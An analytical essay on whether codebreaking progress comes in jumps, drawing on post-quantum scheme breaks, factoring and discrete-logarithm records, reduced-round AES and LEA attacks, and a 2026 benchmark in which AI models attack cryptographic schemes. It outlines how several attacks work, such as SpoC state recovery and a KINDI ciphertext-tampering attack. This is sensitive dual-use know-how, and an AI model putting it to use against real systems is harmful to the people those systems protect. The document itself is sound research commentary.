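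The 2005 break of SHA-1 barely counts as a jump when the drop in attack cost is averaged over the preceding years. SHA-1 lost 11 bits of security after ten quiet years, or about one bit a year. This average may understate what Wang's team achieved, because hash functions had no history of losing a bit a year, but it shows how much of the shock came from the long wait.

The choice of key size matters almost as much as the rate. A single discovery reduced the security of HAWK-256 by about 26 bits, HAWK-512 by 42 bits and HAWK-1024 by 106 bits. At two bits a year, that is a discontinuity of 12, 20 or 52 years, depending on the version. An attack that halves the problem removes more bits from a larger version, so a graph of the largest version will always show the largest jump.

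With these qualifications, the 2022 falls in the attack costs of SIKE and Rainbow look like real jumps, and HAWK's fall probably was one too. The 2017 SHA-1 collision looked like a jump only because the break was not counted until someone demonstrated it. The verdict on Rainbow changed in 2020 because a moderate advance happened to bring its attack cost below the threshold.

### A claimed security level is not a trend

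A more basic objection to this way of counting is that the starting point for each fall is usually the designers' own estimate. If they say that breaking their scheme takes 2^128 operations and somebody does it in a second, we record a loss of more than 90 bits. But perhaps the scheme was always that weak, and any competent cryptanalyst could have broken it in the same way ten years earlier. In that case our opinion of the scheme has changed, but nobody has necessarily become better at breaking codes.

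This is clearly right for many of the schemes in Bernstein's tables. NIST posted the submissions in 2017, and the attacks on HILA5, HK17, Lepton and McNie all date from the same year. The attack on HK17's 128-bit version took about 2^16 simple computations. That 112-bit drop came from a mistake by the designers that other people noticed as soon as they looked, not from a few weeks of progress in cryptanalysis. For this reason, all 21 of the first-round breaks are suspect as evidence of discontinuous progress, including the 14 that researchers demonstrated.

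The objection is weaker when the starting point is the work required by the best attack others had found after a long search. SHA-1's 2^80 was the work required by a real method, and nobody had beaten it in ten years. SIKE's starting point was similar. Such a figure is a measurement, but only of what people had thought of so far. When it falls by 89 bits, at least one person can do something that nobody publicly knew how to do a month earlier.

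Even then, the fall measures progress against only one scheme. If cryptanalysts had become much more capable in general, we would expect other schemes to weaken at about the same time. Wang's work on hash functions fits this pattern rather well. Between August 2004 and February 2005, she and her colleagues used closely related methods to attack MD4, MD5, RIPEMD, HAVAL-128 and SHA-1. SHA-1 lost only 11 bits of security, far fewer than SIKE, but Wang's work may still be the best example of a sudden gain in ability among the four histories.

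The attack on SIKE passes only in part, because it broke a whole family of schemes that published the extra points but not other schemes based on walks between curves, which don't publish them. The attack on HAWK is even narrower. Straznickas and Weis explain that it doesn't apply to Falcon and wouldn't apply to a HAWK-like scheme built on certain other number systems.

People disagree about what the HAWK attack implies about ability. Cong Ling, one of the researchers behind the false alarm in June, told NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis", in a message that Saarinen reproduces. He added that AI had outpaced his own team, which had been working on other ways to shrink the problem. Saarinen observes that HAWK's designers knew most of the ingredients well. Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, likewise finds that the attack applies existing tools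 much more thoroughly but contains no fundamentally new mathematics, and he regards that as the worrying part.

These views are compatible. The mathematics needed to break HAWK was more or less in place by May 2025, when van Gent and Pulles published their theorem. The attack still needed somebody with the time and patience to go through the possible symmetries, and about $100,000 of computing turned out to be a substitute. The person supervising the model wasn't a specialist in lattices. If that is a jump, it is in how easily people can search for attacks. The 42 bits that HAWK-512 lost are a poor measure of it, because they depend on how much weaker HAWK was than its designers believed, which was settled when they designed it.

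## Progress on factoring, discrete logarithms and weakened ciphers

We noticed SHA-1, Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK because people had adopted or shortlisted them and someone then broke them. Measuring how much work an attack takes, instead of recording only whether a scheme is broken, doesn't remove this selection effect. For a control, we need targets that researchers attack and report progress on whether or not anyone uses them.

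The best-known example is a list of large numbers that the company behind RSA began publishing in 1991, with cash prizes for factoring them. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into the two primes that make it up. The list grew to 54 numbers, ranging from 100 to 617 digits. The contest ended in 2007, but researchers are still factoring larger numbers from the list.

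Nobody ever protected anything with the challenge numbers, so the deployment filter doesn't apply to them. Results are recorded by size rather than by whether a system is broken, so factoring a 140-digit number counts as a 140-digit record however long the keys in real use are. The targets also stay fixed, whereas designers lengthen keys or add rounds when attackers get close. Weakened ciphers share these properties. No one would use AES with seven rounds, and cryptanalysts publish how much computation an attack on it needs even when that is far too much to carry out. If selection accounted for all the jumps in cryptanalysis, progress in series like these should be smooth.

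### Factoring records since 1970

These are some of the records for numbers that have no special form to make them easier:

| Date | Digits | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 20 | early methods |
| 1980 | about 50 | continued fractions |
| 1988 | 106 | quadratic sieve |
| 1991 | 116 | quadratic sieve |
| 1994 | 129 | quadratic sieve |
| 1999 | 155 | number field sieve |
| 2005 | 200 | number field sieve |
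| 2009 | 232 | number field sieve |
| December 2019 | 240 | number field sieve |
| February 2020 | 250 | number field sieve |
| 3 September 2026 | 260 | number field sieve on graphics processors |
| 19 September 2026 | 270 | number field sieve on graphics processors |

AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring*, which uses data up to 2017, reports that the factoring record grew by an average of about 4.5 digits a year since 1970 and about 6 a year between 1988 and 2009. The largest step in that period, from 200 to 232 digits, equalled more than five years of progress at the earlier rate. It came more than four and a half years after the previous record, so the discontinuity was only about one year of progress.

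Progress then slowed, and the next eight digits took ten years. The ten after that took less than three months. Measured against the rate of that slow decade alone, the step from 240 to 250 digits is a 12-year discontinuity, which AI Impacts would call moderate. Measured against the average rate since 1970, the discontinuity is two years. According to *Integer Factoring Records*, the same six people set both records. There would be no apparent jump if they had announced only the 250-digit record.

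The two records of September 2026 drew more attention. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260, the 260-digit number on the list, and joked that he had used "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* could only guess at his method. Lu explained it six days later. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, reports that he used the number field sieve, the standard algorithm.

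The sieve looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. Unless the two numbers are related in a trivial way, their difference shares an easily extracted factor with the target. To build the squares, the program searches an enormous number of candidates for "relations", the ones that break up entirely into small primes. It then combines relations so that every prime appears an even number of times.

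Lu's program collected about 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and produced a matrix of about 656 million rows. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). Sieving took 3,813 of these, setting up the search 643, and solving the matrix 467. Lu had enough processors to finish in about two weeks, and he puts the equivalent cost at $414,000.

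Sixteen days after Lu's post, Stephen Weis published the factors of a 270-digit number in *RSA-896* (2026). Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, had used Claude and idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing software and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running for the full ten days. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists a third number, RSA-270, which is almost exactly the same size and was factored with the same sieve in 2026.

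A gain of ten digits in 16 days falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, although it sounds like a leap. It is a discontinuity of a little over two years at the average rate of progress since 1970, and of six years at the slower rate since 2009.

### Hardware and algorithms

It is hard to say how much of this progress came from better mathematics, because new records have tended to use more computing. AI Impacts estimates that the computing used for the records grew about ten-thousand-fold between 1990 and 2010. Computing per dollar grew even more, so the records roughly track what people could factor on a fixed budget. AI Impacts suggests with low confidence that algorithms in general contribute 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware does.

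Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* runs the older quadratic sieve entirely on modern GPUs. In July 2026 it factored RSA-155, apparently the largest number anyone has factored with that algorithm. The quadratic sieve last held the overall factoring record in 1994, with a 129-digit number. Faster machines and better programming have therefore added 26 digits to the quadratic sieve's record in 32 years, while the overall record has grown by 141 digits. This rough comparison probably understates what hardware can do, since few people have tried to push the quadratic sieve further since a better algorithm replaced it.

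*RSA-250 Factored* (2020) puts the work for the previous record at about 2,700 years on one processor core. Emmanuel Thomé, who took part in it, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much, or some 8,000 core-years. Lu needed between 13 and 14 GPU-years, but much of that difference is because a GPU is faster than a core. Lu thinks his code reduced the computation needed for sieving to about a tenth of what the best publicly known method requires. If ten extra digits triple the work, a tenfold reduction is worth about 21 digits, or nearly five years at the long-run rate. The reduction came from engineering, with AI coding agents helping to write and tune the GPU code, and involved no new algorithm.

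Even a new algorithm need not produce a jump. Cryptanalysts classify factoring algorithms by a number a, for which the running time is written L[a]. Leaving out constants, L[a] for a target N is

exp((ln N)^a · (ln ln N)^(1−a))

The work grows exponentially with the number of digits if a is 1, and only polynomially if a is 0. The quadratic sieve has a = 1/2 and the number field sieve has a = 1/3, so the number field sieve's work grows far more slowly. Yet the number field sieve first took the record in 1996 with a 130-digit number, just one digit longer than the quadratic sieve's record. The two sieves happened to be about equally fast near the largest sizes people could factor at the time, so the newer one pulled ahead only gradually.

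These running times are estimates that rest on unproven assumptions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that in November 2026 Google's AI system Cogentic proved that a deterministic algorithm can factor any number in L[1/3] time. The best proven result since 1992 had been L[1/2], so a graph of proven running times would show a jump after 34 years, but a graph of numbers factored shows no such jump. Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger explains in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) that the proof concerns the running time of the existing sieve and doesn't give attackers a faster one.

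In a more practical advance the same month, AI agents at Google DeepMind found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Keys of 2,048 bits, the usual minimum today, remain secure. Breaking one would take about ten billion times the work of factoring RSA-260, according to an estimate in *New RSA number factored*.

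### The discrete logarithm records of 2013

Many public-key schemes rely on a different problem, the discrete logarithm. In ordinary arithmetic, it is easy to find the x for which 2^x = 1,024. Finding such an exponent is hard in a finite field, a number system with a limited number of elements, because the successive powers of an element follow no visible pattern. The characteristic of a field is the number of 1s that must be added together to get 0. Most deployed systems use fields whose characteristic is a huge prime. When the characteristic is small, usually 2 or 3, the elements behave like polynomials.

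Here are some of the records in small characteristic, with the computing time where it helps the comparison:

| Date | Characteristic | Field size in bits | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2 | 401 | |
| 2002 | 2 | 607 | |
| 2005 | 2 | 613 | |
| 2012 | 3 | 923 | about 900,000 |
| February 2013 | 2 | 1,778 | about 220 |
| March 2013 | 2 | 4,080 | about 14,000 |
| May 2013 | 2 | 6,168 | under 550 |
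| January 2014 | 2 | 9,234 | about 400,000 |
| July 2019 | 2 | 30,750 | about 25 million |

The discrete logarithm record set in May 2013 was for a field nearly seven times as long, in bits, as the one in the 2012 record, but it took less than a thousandth of the computation, so faster computers can't explain the advance.

Attacks on this problem begin by computing the logarithms of a small set of simple elements, here polynomials of low degree. This requires relations, much as factoring does. Until 2013, attackers found them by generating polynomials more or less at random and keeping the few that split into low-degree factors.

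The French cryptanalyst Antoine Joux found a way to make most of this luck unnecessary. Over a field with q elements, the polynomial x^q − x always splits into q factors of degree one. Replacing x with a fraction (ax + b)/(cx + d), with a, b, c and d from a slightly larger field, produces roughly q³ more polynomials that also split into factors of degree one. Joux also represented the big field so that x^q equals a fraction of very low degree. The other side of each equation then has low degree and a good chance of splitting too, so relations take very little computation to find. A group in Dublin independently developed a similar approach and set two records of its own that spring.

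Don Coppersmith reached a running time of L[1/3] in 1984, and Joux's method lowered it to about L[1/4]. Ignoring constants, the work falls from 2^45 to 2^30 for a 1,000-bit field, and from 2^118 to 2^68 for a 10,000-bit field.

In June 2013 Joux, Thomé, Razvan Barbulescu and Pierrick Gaudry sped up the part that was still slow, finding the logarithm of an arbitrary element. They showed how to express the logarithm of a polynomial of degree D in terms of the logarithms of polynomials of at most half that degree. Each step replaces one term with many, but at most a fixed power of q. After about log₂ D steps only simple elements remain, so the total number of terms is about q^(c·log D) for a constant c. When q is about as large as the degree, this is quasi-polynomial.

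Anthropic's lattice algorithm of November 2026 has the same type of growth at fixed rank, but it has not produced any records. The early 2013 records in small characteristic were set without the quasi-polynomial algorithm, which came later.

Between 1992 and 2005, the record in characteristic 2 rose by about 16 bits a year. Given that rate, the step to 1,778 bits was a discontinuity of about 64 years' progress by AI Impacts' formula. Including the 923-bit record in characteristic 3 reduces this to about 32 years.

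Both figures overstate the new method's advantage, because the record-setters chose fields with a convenient structure (1,778 is 14 × 127). Fields whose size in bits is a prime number have less structure to exploit. The record for those went from 613 bits in 2005 to 809 in April 2013 with the older method, then to 1,279 in October 2014 with the newer techniques. That last step is still a discontinuity of about 23 years.

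The computation needed to attack a fixed target also fell sharply. Cryptographers had proposed a scheme whose security depended on discrete logarithms in a particular 4,892-bit field of characteristic 2, and had rated it at 128 bits. A 2013 analysis concluded that the new methods did not affect its security. Within a year, Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel had reduced the estimate to 59 bits. Even at an assumed earlier rate of five bits a year, that 69-bit fall would have taken more than 13 years.

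The 2013 jump in discrete logarithm records for fields of small characteristic was a real jump on a graded measure, and the deployment filter did not create it. If anything, the filter hid it. Few widely used systems relied on such fields, so somebody who followed only the failures of deployed schemes would hardly have noticed the jump. In fields with a large prime characteristic, the record rose from 768 bits in 2016 to 795 bits in 2019. The 795-bit computation took around 3,200 core-years with the number field sieve.

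### What one more round of AES costs

For weakened ciphers, the natural measure is the resources needed for the best attack on a given number of rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of codebreaking tasks for AI models, collects the best earlier attacks on AES. The table compares them with the attacks that cryptanalysts knew in the cipher's early years.

| Rounds | Early attacks (1998–2000) | Best attack before July 2026 |
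|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^40 | 2^16 |
| 6 | 2^72 | 2^40 |
| 7 | 2^120 | 2^99 |

Adding a sixth round to AES multiplies the work of the best attack by 2^24, and adding a seventh multiplies it by another 2^59. An early attack by the cipher's designers helps explain these increases. AES works on a block of 16 bytes, and each round mixes them so that changing one byte affects four bytes after one round and all 16 after two.

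The attacker encrypts 256 messages that differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value. After three rounds, the 256 results always add up to zero in every position under XOR, which is binary addition without carrying. To attack four rounds, the attacker guesses one byte of the last round's key, undoes the last round for that byte, and checks whether the sum is zero. That takes only 2^8 guesses. With a fifth round, the byte to be checked depends on four bytes of the final key and one byte of the key before it, so the attacker has to guess 40 bits. A sixth round adds four more bytes, for a total of 72 bits. With a seventh, the check involves all 16 bytes of the last key, and guessing those is as much work as trying every key.

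Later attacks are much better, but the same spreading hinders them all, which makes the number of rounds a crude measure of progress. Leaving aside attacks that barely beat a full key search, cryptanalysts have been stuck at seven rounds of AES-128 since 2000, although attacking those seven rounds now takes considerably less work.

Anthropic's attack of July 2026 is the latest step in that fall. It improves on a 2013 method in which the attacker stores a huge table of intermediate results and looks for matches. At one stage, the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings, and the resulting attack is 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of eight to ten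 bits.

This gain is within one line of attack. The new attack needs 2^105 chosen messages, while the older version that Fluri and colleagues list needs 2^97 messages and 2^99 operations. If we count the victim's encryptions, the older version still requires less work. Either way there is no discontinuity, because the work needed to attack seven rounds fell by about 1.6 bits a year between 2000 and 2013, and a drop of ten bits in the 13 years since is slower than that.

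The results look very different for LEA, a South Korean cipher for small devices and an international standard with 24 rounds. By Anthropic's account, the best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work. Mythos Preview found an attack that uses fewer than 2^30 messages and recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer, or "in just a few hours" according to another passage of the same post. An hour on a machine that tests a billion keys a second is about 2^42 operations, so the work fell by a factor of about 2^44 and the data by even more. The attack is easy to verify by picking a random key and checking whether the program finds it. In July Anthropic was still investigating how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, and how it extends to 14 rounds.

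LEA dates from 2013, so at most 13 years separate the two attacks. The discontinuity is at least 31 years if the earlier rate of progress was one bit a year, and at least nine if it was two bits a year. At five bits a year, there might be no discontinuity. The full cipher has 11 more rounds, so the jump didn't change whether it counts as broken. The number of rounds that cryptanalysts could attack on paper didn't change either. Only the attack complexity for a version of LEA that nobody uses shows the jump, so neither the deployment filter nor a yes-or-no verdict can have produced it.

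Anthropic reports a similar result for six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, the runner-up in the AES competition. Previously published attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions, but the new attack is practical.

### Famous targets and neglected ones

These series are free of the deployment filter, but they have other selection effects. AI Impacts studied factoring because its progress was well documented, and a problem that attracts a new record every year or two is more likely than most to look smooth. People remember discrete logarithms in small characteristic largely because of what happened in 2013, and LEA is in the comparison because an AI company announced a result on it. So we can't use these cases to estimate how often jumps occur, but one clear case is enough to show that they can occur without the filter and the verdict.

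LEA may not be a clear case. If very few people had tried to attack 13 rounds, then 2^86 reflected how little effort they had made, and the new attack may have amounted to many years of ordinary progress at once. Anthropic's other results support this explanation. The same model gained less than a factor of ten on SHA-1 and on the cipher Salsa20, both of which cryptanalysts have studied heavily, and eight to ten bits on seven-round AES. Serpent is well known, but cryptanalysts had published theoretical attacks on ten or more of its rounds since 2001 and had little reason to go back and reduce the computation needed for a six-round attack.

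Attacks on AES improved quickly while cryptanalysts were catching up, then levelled off. The computation needed to attack six rounds fell from 2^72 to 2^44 within about two years of the designers' first analysis, but only to 2^40 over the next quarter of a century. If neglect explains most of the jump on LEA, attacks on 13 and 14 rounds should follow the same pattern. The drop in computation for LEA was still real, since nobody had publicly shown how to recover a 13-round key in practice before 2026. But it is weak evidence that anyone had a much better idea than earlier cryptanalysts, rather than more time to spend on LEA.

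The same explanation doesn't account for the 2013 advance. Specialists had been trying to improve on Coppersmith's algorithm for 29 years, and Joux himself had set records with the older methods. Interest in fields of small characteristic had also grown during the 2000s because designers wanted to use them in new kinds of encryption. The running time still stayed at L[1/3] until researchers found a new source of relations.

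Researchers have studied factoring even more, and the best practical algorithm for it has also had a running time of L[1/3] since around 1990. Its smooth record may therefore be partly due to chance. Joux's trick depends on a polynomial that splits completely, and nobody has published an equivalent for whole numbers. If somebody did, we should expect the factoring record to jump too.

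## Which attacks are looked for, published and remembered

The resources needed to attack 13-round LEA may have fallen so far because few people had worked on it before. Similar doubts apply to much of the public record of codebreaking, which includes an attack only if somebody looks for it, finds it and publishes it. Cryptanalysts concentrate on prominent targets, seldom report failed attempts, and keep some discoveries secret. Unlike the deployment filter, which selects among schemes, these habits select among attacks, and they can make progress look abrupt even on a graph of the resources an attack needs.

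### Where cryptanalysts spend their time

NIST chose 28 unbroken schemes for the second round of its earlier competition and rejected 20 others. Cryptanalysts later broke ten of the chosen schemes but only two of the rejected ones. One explanation Bernstein considers is that NIST's choice attracted attackers. If so, the rejected schemes might be just as weak but less studied.

To estimate how uneven the attention would have to be, suppose that 40% of the schemes in each group have a flaw and that cryptanalysts find flaws at a constant rate within each group. They have then found 89% of the flaws in the chosen schemes and 25% of those in the rejected ones, which requires a discovery rate about eight times as high for the chosen schemes. If every scheme in both groups has a flaw, the ratio is still about four. It seems possible, though somewhat doubtful, that attention alone could produce a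 difference this large.

Bernstein's evidence is mixed. GeMSS, Gui and DualModeMS are signature schemes of the same type, and NIST kept only GeMSS. Three researchers later published an attack on the whole type and used GeMSS for their worked examples, as we would expect if NIST's choice had drawn them to it.

But the attack also applied to the two rejected schemes. The work it requires, leaving out constant factors, is a base number raised to a power between 2 and 3. By Bernstein's figures, the base is about 2^46 for the original GeMSS, 2^40 for DualModeMS and 2^31 for Gui, so the rejected schemes were weaker against it. (A revised GeMSS had the lowest base, about 2^27.) He lists none of the three as broken, because the exponent, the constants and the work added by memory use are too uncertain.

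Several other rejected schemes also closely resemble chosen ones. Gravity-SPHINCS is very similar to SPHINCS+, QC-MDPC resembles BIKE, and a better general attack on lattices weakens lattice schemes by similar amounts whether or not NIST kept them. Studying one of these schemes therefore largely means studying its relative too. The hypothesis could apply more strongly to rejected schemes with no such relative.

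In a stronger version of the hypothesis, NIST chose well, but this is hard to see because cryptanalysts have neglected the schemes it rejected. If they broke six more of the 20 rejected schemes and none of the chosen ones, the failure rate of the whole pool would rise to 37.5%, just above the 35.7% for NIST's choices. Bernstein suggests testing such ideas directly by studying how cryptanalysts spend their time and how that affects when they find attacks.

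A competition's rules can also steer researchers towards certain kinds of attack. Under NIST's target, a scheme counted as broken if an attack needed fewer than roughly 2^128 ordinary operations or 2^64 quantum operations. For almost all the submissions, the best known attacks were closer to the first limit, so a cryptanalyst who wanted to break something had more reason to work on ordinary attacks. None of the breaks Bernstein lists came from a quantum attack, although the competition was meant to find schemes that withstand quantum computers.

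As an example of this possible effect, he cites a 2020 paper on lattice enumeration, which estimated that a quantum version of the method would beat earlier quantum attacks at sizes that matter in practice. The paper stressed that this did not affect the security levels claimed under NIST's rules, and until 2023 nobody published a detailed analysis of the quantum resources it would need. If people did neglect quantum attacks on lattices, that may partly explain why Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 seemed sudden.

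### Two hours for every scheme

To tell how weak a scheme is from how little attention it has received, somebody would have to put the same effort into attacking every scheme. CryptanalysisBench, which Fluri and colleagues released in July 2026, comes closest to this. Its 191 tasks come mostly from four NIST competitions and include schemes that NIST rejected long ago. Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. Of the other 142, four, including Rainbow, had known practical attacks that take too long for the test, and the rest had none.

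An AI model gets the source code of a scheme and two hours to write a program that attacks it. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the requests that a real attacker could make. The attack counts only if it works again with fresh keys, and each model gets two tries. This makes success easy to check, but it excludes theoretical attacks that can't be run in practice, such as one that needs 2^90 operations.

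Each of the five models tested broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 schemes with known attacks. Each also broke between six and 12 of the other schemes at full strength, and together they broke 14 different ones. Only two of those 14 had a genuine design flaw.

One was SpoC, a cipher for small devices that also detects tampering. It normally scrambles its internal state before processing anything, but one version skips this step if the message and the accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who has an empty message and then a short one encrypted can learn the whole internal state as it was after a single scrambling. The scrambling is reversible, so the attacker can run it backwards to recover the key. Two models found this attack independently, and apparently nobody who had studied SpoC had noticed it.

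The other was KINDI, a lattice scheme for sending keys. Many such schemes guard against altered ciphertexts by re-encrypting the decrypted message and checking that the result matches the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, relying on an incorrect proof that only one ciphertext could decrypt to any given key. Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, made small changes to ciphertexts, observed which ones still gave the same key, and used this to work out the secret.

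A graph of the work needed to break SpoC would show an enormous fall, from far beyond any computer to two encryptions. Yet the attack needs no new mathematics, and a specialist who had thought about empty messages could presumably have found it years earlier. As with HK17, the fall mostly reflects how much people had overestimated the scheme's security.

KINDI also bears on Bernstein's hypothesis, because it was one of the 20 unbroken schemes that NIST rejected. Counting the new attack would raise the known failures in that group from two to three. In fact, the models broke 14 schemes at full strength, including six from those 20 and only two, LAKE and LOCKER, from the 28 that NIST chose. Researchers had already broken LAKE and LOCKER on paper.

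We would expect this if the rejected schemes had received less scrutiny, but it is weak evidence. The benchmark leaves out the competition winners, and five of the six attacks on rejected schemes did not exploit the design. Four of those exploited programming mistakes, which designers may have had less reason to fix after NIST dropped their scheme.

The fifth, on LIMA, exploited a gap in the specification, which doesn't require programmers to reject unusual ways of writing the same number. An attacker can therefore alter a ciphertext without changing its meaning. DAGS, another of the 14, uses one hash function for three purposes without requiring programmers to keep them separate. In both cases, a programmer could follow the specification and still produce something insecure. Whether such a scheme counts as broken depends on whether we blame the design or the specification. Ten of the 14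 breaks, including the first four, came from bugs in the code.

Memory is a more serious problem for the results on the 49 older breaks, because the models' training data may have included descriptions of the attacks. Mythos 5 wrote during one task that it knew of attacks but had to "work from first principles". Fluri and colleagues therefore looked closely at AIMer, a signature scheme. Researchers had published an efficient attack on it in May 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs.

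That attack targets a misuse of AIMer in which the same secret is combined with many different public values. Recovering the secret is harder when the attacker sees fewer values. The published method needs only 11 values and about 33 hours. Four of the six models tried on AIMer succeeded at some setting with 25 or more values, but none succeeded with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the published method. So the models can do some cryptanalysis they haven't read about, though their score on the 49 known breaks probably overstates how much.

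Equal time is not quite equal effort either, because the models' training data presumably contains far more about AES than about SpoC, so past human attention still affects what they find. More time also helps a great deal. Mythos 5 broke 42 of the 49 schemes with known attacks when given two hours per task, and 47 when given 16. Breaking SIKE took almost nine hours. Across the whole benchmark, Mythos 5 solved 57 tasks only with more time, and in 49 of them it had already located the weakness within two hours.

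Scores can jump even when the targets are fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 schemes, and the next version, Sonnet 4.6, broke 34. Yes-or-no scoring may explain part of this jump, because Sonnet 4.5 often named the right attack but failed to turn it into working code, which the benchmark scores the same as finding no attack. Neither the deployment filter nor uneven attention can explain the jump.

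### Failed attempts and faulty lists

The benchmark also reports failures, which is unusual. AI models tried 142 schemes and found new design flaws in two, or about one in 70. Someone who heard only about those two might conclude that such flaws are everywhere. Cryptanalysts who spend a month on a cipher and find nothing rarely write a paper about it, so for most published breaks nobody knows how many other attempts failed.

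CIRG, the group of cryptographers that reviewed Anthropic's lattice results, has asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they devoted to each. Suppose a company breaks one scheme in 2025 and ten in 2026. Announcements of the breaks alone wouldn't show whether its success rate had changed. The rate would be the same if the company had examined 100 schemes in the first year and 1,000 in the second, with the same effort on each, but would have risen tenfold if it had examined 100 in both years.

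The effort matters because a failed attack is evidence of security only if the attacker had a good chance of succeeding. In the earlier example, a scheme that has just passed review has a 27% chance of a hidden flaw. If a search that would find 60% of such flaws finds nothing, the chance drops to 13%. If the search would find only 5% of them, the chance drops only to 26%, yet either result could be reported as "resisted attack."

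CIRG called Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on plain lattices "meaningful evidence" that mainstream schemes built on them are secure. To judge how strong that evidence is, we would need to know how thoroughly Anthropic's models had searched.

Failures reported over several years would be even more useful for judging discontinuities, because we could then plot successes per unit of effort instead of listing the dates of successes. The set of schemes attacked would have to stay the same, since a company could raise its success rate by moving to easier targets.

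Published attacks can also be overlooked or misreported. When Bernstein checked his list of first-round breaks against an existing table of attacks on the same 69 submissions, the two differed on 14 of them. About half of the differences came from reasonable choices about what to count, such as whether to include attacks on software. Others were mistakes. The table omitted the 2018 attack on Picnic. It also listed possible attacks on SIKE, apparently because of a misreading of the comment that SIKE was harder to attack than its designers thought. NIST had announced an attack on another scheme, pqNTRUSign, and later admitted that it had no concrete attack.

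Some of these mistakes make a scheme look weaker than it is and others make it look stronger, so they may not bias the overall count much. They distort the history of a single scheme more. If someone overlooks an early partial attack, the later break will look more sudden than it was.

### What the designers of DES knew

The best-known case of a secret attack concerns DES, which IBM designed in consultation with the NSA. The cipher uses small lookup tables, called S-boxes, to replace each group of six bits with four bits. IBM didn't explain how it had chosen the tables, and some critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness.

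In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way to attack ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference spreads from round to round. A good cipher would make every resulting difference about equally likely. In practice, some are more common, and these let the attacker test guesses at part of the key without guessing all of it.

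The cost depends on how often a useful pattern of differences survives the whole cipher. Biham and Shamir found a pattern that gets through two rounds of DES about once in 234 tries. Their attack on all 16 rounds needs it to succeed six times in a row:

(1/234)^6 ≈ 2^−47

The attack on DES needs about 2^47 chosen messages, which hardly any attacker could collect. In theory, it is only slightly better than trying every key. If the S-boxes had let the pattern through once in 16 tries, the attack would have needed only about 2^24 messages, or 17 million, and would have been a serious threat to DES. Other ciphers of the time, such as FEAL, were far easier to break with the same method.

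DES held up against differential cryptanalysis because its designers at IBM had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher, disclosed this in 1994. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the S-box design would have revealed the technique.

Public knowledge of differential cryptanalysis jumped in 1990, but IBM and the NSA had known about it for at least 16 years. Biham and Shamir discovered it independently, so what open researchers could do really did jump. A graph that included secret work would show the advance in 1974 or earlier. The advance might well be a jump on that graph too, but nobody outside IBM and the NSA knows whether the idea came to IBM all at once or over several years.

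Secrecy can make gradual progress look like a jump. If a secret group reduces the work an attack requires by two bits a year for 16 years and then publishes, everyone else sees a drop of 32 bits in one day. Secrecy can also hide a jump permanently, if the group never publishes and nobody rediscovers the attack. We can't tell from the public record which of these is more common.

### The discoveries of December 2026

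A current case may turn out to resemble DES. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes their joint statement as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But in its own notice the same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

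The two descriptions may be compatible. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An attack that is still too expensive for anyone to run doesn't threaten today's card payments, but it matters for data that must stay secret for 30 years.

The NSA did not say whether the discoveries went beyond what was already public. Anthropic had published its lattice results two days earlier, so readers could reasonably wonder whether the warning was about those. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses they had found were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

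The companies said they made the discoveries "in recent months" and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that academic cryptographers have mostly kept silent and that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Reports on 6 December still did not name an algorithm.

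The discovery has some outside confirmation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calling it new and valid. The NSA had briefed the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service. GCHQ and the NSA are among the few organizations that might already have known of such a weakness, and after DES, we can't be sure they would tell us if they had.

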